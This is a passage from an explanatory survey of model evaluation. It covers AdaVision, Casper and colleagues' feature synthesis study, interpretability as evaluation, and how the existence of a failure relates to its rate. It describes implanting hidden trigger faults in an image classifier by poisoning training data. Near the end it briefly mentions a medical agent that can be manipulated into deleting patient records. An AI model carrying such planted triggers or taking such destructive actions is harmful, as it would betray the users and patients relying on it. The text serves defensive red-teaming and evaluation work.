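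Gao and colleagues then collected new pictures for each topic to check whether the topics described real weaknesses. A leading classifier failed on 28.5% of pictures from AdaVision's topics, compared with 1.3% for general descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". An automatic method that groups a model's errors on an existing test set produced topics with failure rates of 7% to 9%, even after the researchers discarded descriptions that made no sense. People seem to help because they can guess why a model fails and test that guess on more pictures.

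Training the classifier on 600 pictures from the AdaVision topics raised its accuracy on new pictures of those topics from 72.6% to 91.2% without lowering its accuracy on ImageNet. So developers can repair a fault without knowing how common it is. But the search covers only the images in the pool, and Gao and colleagues caution that web images may be unsuitable for specialised fields such as medicine or satellite photography.

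### Making inputs from a model's internal features

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that any tool that depends on a dataset can only show how a model responds to features the user can sample in advance. Feature synthesis avoids this limit by building an image, often from random noise, and adjusting it until the model gives a chosen answer with high confidence. If a classifier has learned to label any image containing a fork as a cicada, the image synthesized for "cicada" should start to look like a fork.

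To measure how well this works, the researchers implanted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small part of its training data. There were four of each kind:

- A *patch* fault responds to a small picture pasted into an image. A smiley face, for example, makes the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- A *style* fault responds to the texture of the whole image, such as the spots of a jaguar.
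- A *natural feature* fault responds to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork or a sandwich.

The researchers applied seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones, then showed the images to 1,000 people. A separate group of 100 saw the images from each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. For each fault, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style faults. The group that saw images from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

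These results still compare well with those of 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. Casper and colleagues gave those tools images containing the patches, and most struggled to do better than a program that only marks edges.

Finding a real fault would probably be harder. Participants chose from options that included the right answer, and Casper and colleagues note that implanted faults tend to be unusually strong associations. The synthesis methods were also given the classifier's wrong answer in advance, while someone checking an unfamiliar classifier might have to try all 1,000 of its classes. Because the images are synthetic, an evaluator who sees something like a fork has to test the classifier on photographs of forks before concluding that they cause the error.

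### Interpretability as a form of evaluation

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. At a hospital where the lung and the scanner mark are both reliable cues, for example, a classifier that uses one might give the same answers as a classifier that uses the other. If evaluators could see the reasons, they could predict which model would fail elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that explanations can serve this purpose only if an intervention could prove them wrong, they hold up when researchers repeat the analysis on other runs and inputs, and they predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

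| Method | Can be proved wrong | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which answer through concepts named by people | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, read as showing which inputs matter | No | No | No |
| Probes, small classifiers trained on activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

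None of the four families meets all three standards. The researchers based these ratings on their judgement of the literature, not on an experiment, but they give concrete grounds for doubt. In one study they cite, analysing a model on chat data revealed a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

An invented example in the paper shows why interpretability may still require other data. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to male doctors could represent "doctor" or "man", and no example from that data can distinguish the two. If it represents "doctor", the model may be assigning gender by profession. To find out, the evaluator needs sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs, which lie outside the training distribution. Lee and colleagues therefore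 present interpretability as an addition to behavioural tests. Evaluators can use it to choose unfamiliar inputs, but they still need to test the model on them.

### The existence of a failure and its rate

A test written from a rule or found by searching can prove that a failure exists, but how often the failure occurs in use also depends on how often its trigger appears. Suppose a detector misses 30% of stop signs partly covered by snow and 1% of all others. If one sign in 1,000 is partly covered, the detector misses 1.03% of signs overall. If one in five is covered, it misses 6.8%. AdaVision could help find the weakness, but telling these cases apart requires information about how often snow partly covers signs on the roads where the detector is used.

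CheckList reports a large difference between a model's results on template sentences and on real ones. The language model BERT, trained to classify film reviews, failed on 84.8% of the template sentences with a negation at the end. Yet it was 91.5% accurate on real review sentences containing any kind of negation, which made up 18% of that test set. If BERT failed just as often on real sentences with a negation at the end, these could be at most a tenth of the sentences with negation, since a larger share would have produced more errors than it made. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the score on the original dataset can be misleading. It is misleading as evidence that BERT understands negation, but it may be a good estimate of how often BERT will misread a film review.

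Worst-case evaluation gives an upper limit on the error rate under the changes it allows, but it doesn't measure how likely those changes are. A developer who has found a failure by any of these methods can sometimes estimate its rate by counting how often its trigger appears in records of use, such as snow-covered signs in a vehicle's camera archive. This again requires data from the deployment, but counting snow-covered signs takes much less work than labelling everything the camera has recorded.

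Some failures should be fixed before release however rare the trigger is, such as a medical agent that can be made to delete patient records. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, and its weight depends on how good the search is at finding faults that exist. In the experiment by Casper and colleagues, people using any single synthesis method missed at least half of the implanted faults on average, even when choosing from eight options that included the right answer.
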